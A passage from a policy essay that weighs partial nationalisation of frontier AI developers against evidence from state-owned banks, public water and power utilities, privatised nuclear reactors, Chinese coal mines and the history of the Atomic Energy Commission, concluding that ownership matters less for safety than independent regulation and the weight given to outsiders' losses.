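Other failures may never come to light. A model might have a dangerous ability that nobody has looked for, or a foreign spy might have copied it without leaving a trace. Models also lose their value within months, so a developer may retire a flawed one before anyone finds the flaw. A state-owned developer could hide failures like these for longer than a bank can hide a bad loan.

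### Rivals and staff

Economists could compare India's state-owned banks with private ones. The Sanders bill would rule out a similar comparison among large American AI developers, since all of them would become half public. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders would nationalise only OpenAI and Anthropic, which would leave Google and Meta for comparison. They also argue that the best models perform and behave much alike. Outsiders would therefore probably notice if a public developer's models became much less useful, though they would find safety harder to compare.

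The banking evidence carries over fairly well if private rivals remain. If the state owns every large developer, accountability would probably fall more than that evidence suggests, and domestic pressure to race would probably be weaker, although foreign developers would still create some pressure.

Low pay and bureaucracy would do more damage at a state-owned AI developer than at a state-owned bank. India's state-owned banks could pay their chief executives about a seventeenth of what new private banks paid and still fill the posts. A frontier developer, by contrast, depends on a small number of researchers whom its rivals would hire at once. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) warns that a nationalised Chinese laboratory could lose its best researchers and fall behind, even with privileged access to state computing. The people best able to recognise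 a dangerous model might also be among the first to leave.

But the same mobility gives staff some protection from politicians. Pakistani loan officers had to fear a transfer to a worse post, whereas a leading AI researcher can resign and find another job within days. In 2018 Google let a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage lapse after thousands of its employees protested. There is therefore less reason to expect political interference, unless the state owns every possible employer or secrecy rules make it hard to leave.

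### Would the state cover the losses?

An AI developer has no depositors, and its collapse would not start a bank run. If OpenAI closed, most of its customers could quickly switch to a rival, which is roughly why Sacks ruled out a federal bailout. The builders and lenders behind its data centres would suffer, but a government could accept those losses more easily than the failure of a large bank. The soft budget constraint should therefore be less of a problem for an AI developer than for a bank.

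Public ownership would remove some of this difference, since voters would own shares that a bankruptcy would make worthless. Military dependence could remove the rest, because a government whose intelligence agencies relied on a developer's models could not easily let it fail, whoever owned it.

### Military value and rivalry between states

Governments have seldom seen their commercial banks as weapons, but according to the Cairo Review article, reports in June 2026 suggested that the US National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model to find weaknesses in Chinese computer networks. The article predicts that Washington will tighten control of private developers in stages, through reporting rules, conditions on releases and secret joint work, and will take them over only in a crisis. Events such as military dependence on the models or a Chinese breakthrough could bring a takeover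 closer.

Rivalry of this kind gives a government a reason to hurry that never applied to state-owned banks. It also gives the government a reason for secrecy, which could keep even a state auditor's findings from the public. Both effects strengthen the forecasts of greater risk and weaker accountability.

A government in a race does not always want speed, however. In 2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, because of a reported way to bypass its safeguards. The Cairo Review cites public reporting that Amazon's cloud business had alerted officials. Anthropic said the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. In its dispute with the Pentagon, by contrast, Anthropic had wanted more limits on the use of its models than the government did.

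These two cases suggest that a state owner might be strict about what the public can do with a model but permissive about what its own agencies can do with it. The private company was not consistently more or less cautious than the government. If the government had owned the company, outsiders might never have learned of either disagreement.

### A bad loan costs the bank's owner

The two industries differ most in who bears the harm. When a state-owned bank makes a bad loan, the state loses money, so the bank studies mostly show how well governments manage their own money. The worst harm from an AI system, such as a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals, would fall mainly on people who neither own the developer nor buy from it.

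Private banks lend better than state-owned banks, but that does not show that private AI developers would be safer. Private owners who guard their money closely don't have the same reason to protect strangers. A government that is careless with its own money, however, may well be careless with other people's safety too.

Suppose a safety test costs 10 and cuts the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. An accident would cost the developer's owner 200 and outsiders 5,000. On average the test saves the owner 2 and outsiders 50, so society should want it. An owner who ignores outsiders will skip it. An owner who counts outsiders' losses at a fraction w of their true size will run it if

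2 + 50w ≥ 10,

which means that w must be at least 16%.

A state that is careless with its own money might count only half of its own loss. It would then run the test if 1 + 50w ≥ 10, so w must be at least 18%. This carelessness, which the bank studies measure, raises the threshold by only two percentage points. The decision depends almost entirely on w, the weight the owner gives to outsiders, and the bank studies provide very little evidence about that.

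Courts can make private owners take outsiders' losses into account by awarding damages, but a company can't pay more than it is worth. This was a problem for the American nuclear industry in the 1950s, when private insurers would cover each reactor for up to $60 million. General Electric told Congress that it would stop work on a plant in Illinois unless the government provided more cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million, a figure its sponsor chose rather arbitrarily. The industry could then build reactors without bearing the full cost of a disaster.

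Dubin and Rothwell's *Preparing for the Improbable* contrasts two later accidents. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 cost the public less than it cost the utility that owned the reactor. The accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, did enormous damage outside the plant. The paper concludes that insurance premiums based on each reactor's riskiness would lead to more safety than equal payments by every owner. Chernobyl belonged to the state and Three Mile Island was privately owned, so state ownership does not guarantee concern for outsiders, but two accidents cannot show which kind of owner is safer on average.

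### Pollution and drinking water

Better evidence comes from industries where public and private owners do the same work and regulators record how often each endangers other people. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2015) compared public and private facilities under two American laws. They studied 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act between 2000 and 2011, and 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, under the Safe Drinking Water Act between 2010 and 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities.

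They adjusted for the state and year, the plant's past record, and the surrounding county's income and unemployment rate. They also adjusted for features such as plant size and whether a utility used groundwater.

| Outcome | Public compared with private |
|---|---|
| Breaking air pollution rules | 9% more likely |
| Serious or persistent air violations | 20% more likely |
| Water violations that threaten health | 14% more |
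| Failures to test water or report the results | 29% more |
| Fine after an air violation | 20% less likely |
| Formal action after a water violation | 3% less likely* |

*Could be due to chance.

The absolute gaps are small. On average, a public water utility would have one extra health violation every 50 years, and one extra failure to test or report every five or six years. The testing failures matter most for AI because a missed test is usually the managers' fault, whereas unclean water can come from a polluted river they do not control. A missed test can also hide a health violation.

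Konisky and Teodoro attribute the results to the different costs that public and private managers face. A private utility can often pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, while a public manager may need politicians to approve a higher charge. A fine on a public utility falls on the public that the regulator is trying to protect, and a regulator can hardly close a town's only water supplier. Public bodies may also have allies who can change the law. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, lost a series of legal battles over its Tellico Dam and then obtained an exemption for it from Congress.

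These comparisons are not experimental. Public hospitals may be the last resort for poor patients and have less to spend on equipment, and county averages capture these differences only roughly. When Konisky and Teodoro added every other kind of large polluter, the gap could have been due to chance. An earlier study of water systems by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded that ownership made little difference, although Konisky and Teodoro read its detailed results as broadly consistent with their own.

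This evidence counts modestly against public ownership as a way to make AI developers safer. It concerns duties that a regulator can check, such as taking samples. It therefore does not contradict the model of unverifiable quality, in which a public manager has less reason than a private one to cut corners when nobody can prove it. Most of the public plants belonged to local governments, while state and federal agencies enforced the rules. A federal regulator might find it even harder to punish a developer that the federal government owned.

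Konisky said that privatising government plants "could be a solution" but was not the only one, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015). Governments could also give public agencies stronger incentives and more help to comply.

### Nuclear reactors after a sale

Safety records also exist for American nuclear reactors. Starting in the late 1990s, utilities whose prices the government regulated sold almost half of these reactors to companies that sold power in competitive markets. Most of the sellers were already private, so comparing safety before and after the sales can help show whether a stronger profit motive makes a dangerous technology less safe, which is the main fear about private AI developers, but not whether state ownership makes it safer.

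In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared reactors that were sold with reactors that were not, before and after the sales. She looked at unplanned power changes, which signal a malfunction, and at fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation. Safety improved, or at least did not worsen, at the reactors that were sold, even though they were generating more power.

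Her explanation is that an unsafe reactor became expensive for its owner. If a reactor produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day and earns $20 on each after running costs, every day of shutdown costs its owner $480,000. A utility whose regulated prices covered its costs had less to lose. Davis and Wolfram's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* found that deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10% rise in operating efficiency, mainly because reactors shut down less often and for less time. But consolidation also left three companies in control of more than a third of the industry's capacity, and owners with more experience might have improved safety without any stronger profit motive.

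The safety gain is uncertain. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as errors in the data and methods and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. When they left out 2008 and 2009, the remaining effect could have been due to chance. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in a short *Comment*. Even if Lei and Tsai are right, their results do not show that the profit motive made reactors less safe.

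Hausman's finding is mild evidence against the fear that private owners will always sacrifice safety, but it transfers poorly to AI. A reactor that malfunctions stops earning money, so its owner partly shares the public's interest in safety. An AI model could help someone attack a hospital and still earn money from everyone else. Hausman also stressed that her explanation depends on a regulator strong enough to shut down an unsafe plant, and that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe. She warned that an owner whose plant was about to close might skip repairs. A private AI developer running out of money might similarly skip safety tests, which is one argument for a state that would keep funding it.

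### Deaths in Chinese coal mines

Evidence from Chinese coal mining seems to support state ownership. In the early 2000s, several times as many miners died per million tonnes of coal in the small mines run by townships, villages and private contractors as in the large mines owned by the central state.

Much of that gap could come from size. Suppose a mechanised mine employs 1,000 people and produces 2 million tonnes a year, while a small mine where people dig by hand would need 1,000 people to produce 200,000 tonnes. If one miner in every 1,000 dies each year in both, the mechanised mine has 0.5 deaths per million tonnes and the hand-worked mine has 5, even though each miner faces the same risk. Large mines can also afford better ventilation and gas detectors, whoever owns them.

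The labels are also misleading. Contractors ran many of the small mines, but the mines formally belonged to township or village governments, so the comparison is partly between two kinds of public owner. Local officials often held shares in the mines they were supposed to inspect, and in 2005 the central government ordered them to give up those shares. National death rates later fell greatly as the government closed thousands of small mines and the remaining ones bought more machinery. These figures are weak evidence for ownership by a large, well-funded state body, and stronger evidence against letting inspectors profit from what they inspect.

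### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) is the closest American precedent for a government that promotes a powerful new technology while protecting the public from it. Congress created the agency in 1946 and gave the government a virtual monopoly on nuclear technology. In 1954 Congress let private companies in and left the AEC to make nuclear weapons, encourage civilian nuclear power and keep the public safe. J. Samuel Walker, a historian at the agency that later took over the safety work, called these three tasks "in many respects inseparable and incompatible" in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999* (Walker, 2000).

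Rivalry between countries made the AEC's job of promoting nuclear power urgent. In 1953 Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, warned of a "nuclear power race" and argued that countries short of energy would drift towards the Soviet Union if the Soviets won. Members of Congress kept threatening to make the AEC build reactors itself if private companies moved too slowly.

In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build an advanced reactor, a fast breeder, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. Outside safety experts advising the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) reported that too little was known to be sure it could run there without endangering the public. While the AEC was still reviewing the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, let slip to Congress that he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The commissioners approved construction three to one, on condition that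 the group resolve the safety questions before starting the reactor. One of the majority admitted that they would not ordinarily have issued the permit, but feared that waiting would delay "a very important program". The AEC refused to give the experts' report to the governor of Michigan. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in October 1966, though nobody was hurt.

In the 1960s the AEC diverted money from safety research on existing reactors to the development of new ones, over its safety staff's objections. Small experiments in 1970 and 1971 then suggested that the emergency cooling systems meant to stop a reactor from melting might fail, because about 90% of the water flowed out through the simulated break without reaching the core. The AEC tried to keep the results from the public, and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it, while it prepared new rules.

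Walker portrays the AEC as concerned about safety. Its staff wrote careful regulations and required backup equipment, and the experiments were poor copies of a real reactor. But the AEC more readily assumed that engineers would solve the safety problems than that companies would build the reactors.

This history shows that a government that badly wants an industry to succeed can weaken its own safety regulation, even without owning shares in the companies. It does not show that state ownership makes reactors less safe, because private utilities owned most of the commercial reactors. Owning half the shares of AI developers, as the Sanders bill proposes, would give the US government a financial reason to weaken AI safety regulation too.

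By 1974, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted separate agencies for promotion and regulation. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) dates the law that split the Atomic Energy Commission to 11 October 1974. The NRC took over regulation the following January as an independent commission with no duty to promote the industry.

The split left the government's own weapons factories without an independent regulator of the same kind. The factories passed to a new research agency and then, in 1977, to the Department of Energy, which owns them, pays contractors to run them and largely regulates their nuclear safety itself. In 1988 Congress added an independent safety board, which can only make recommendations. Decades of weapons work left radioactive waste that the government is still cleaning up.

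A nationalised AI developer could come under either arrangement. If much of its work were secret and military, officials could argue strongly for treating it like the weapons factories, and Congress would need to decide before the takeover whether an outside regulator could stop its work.
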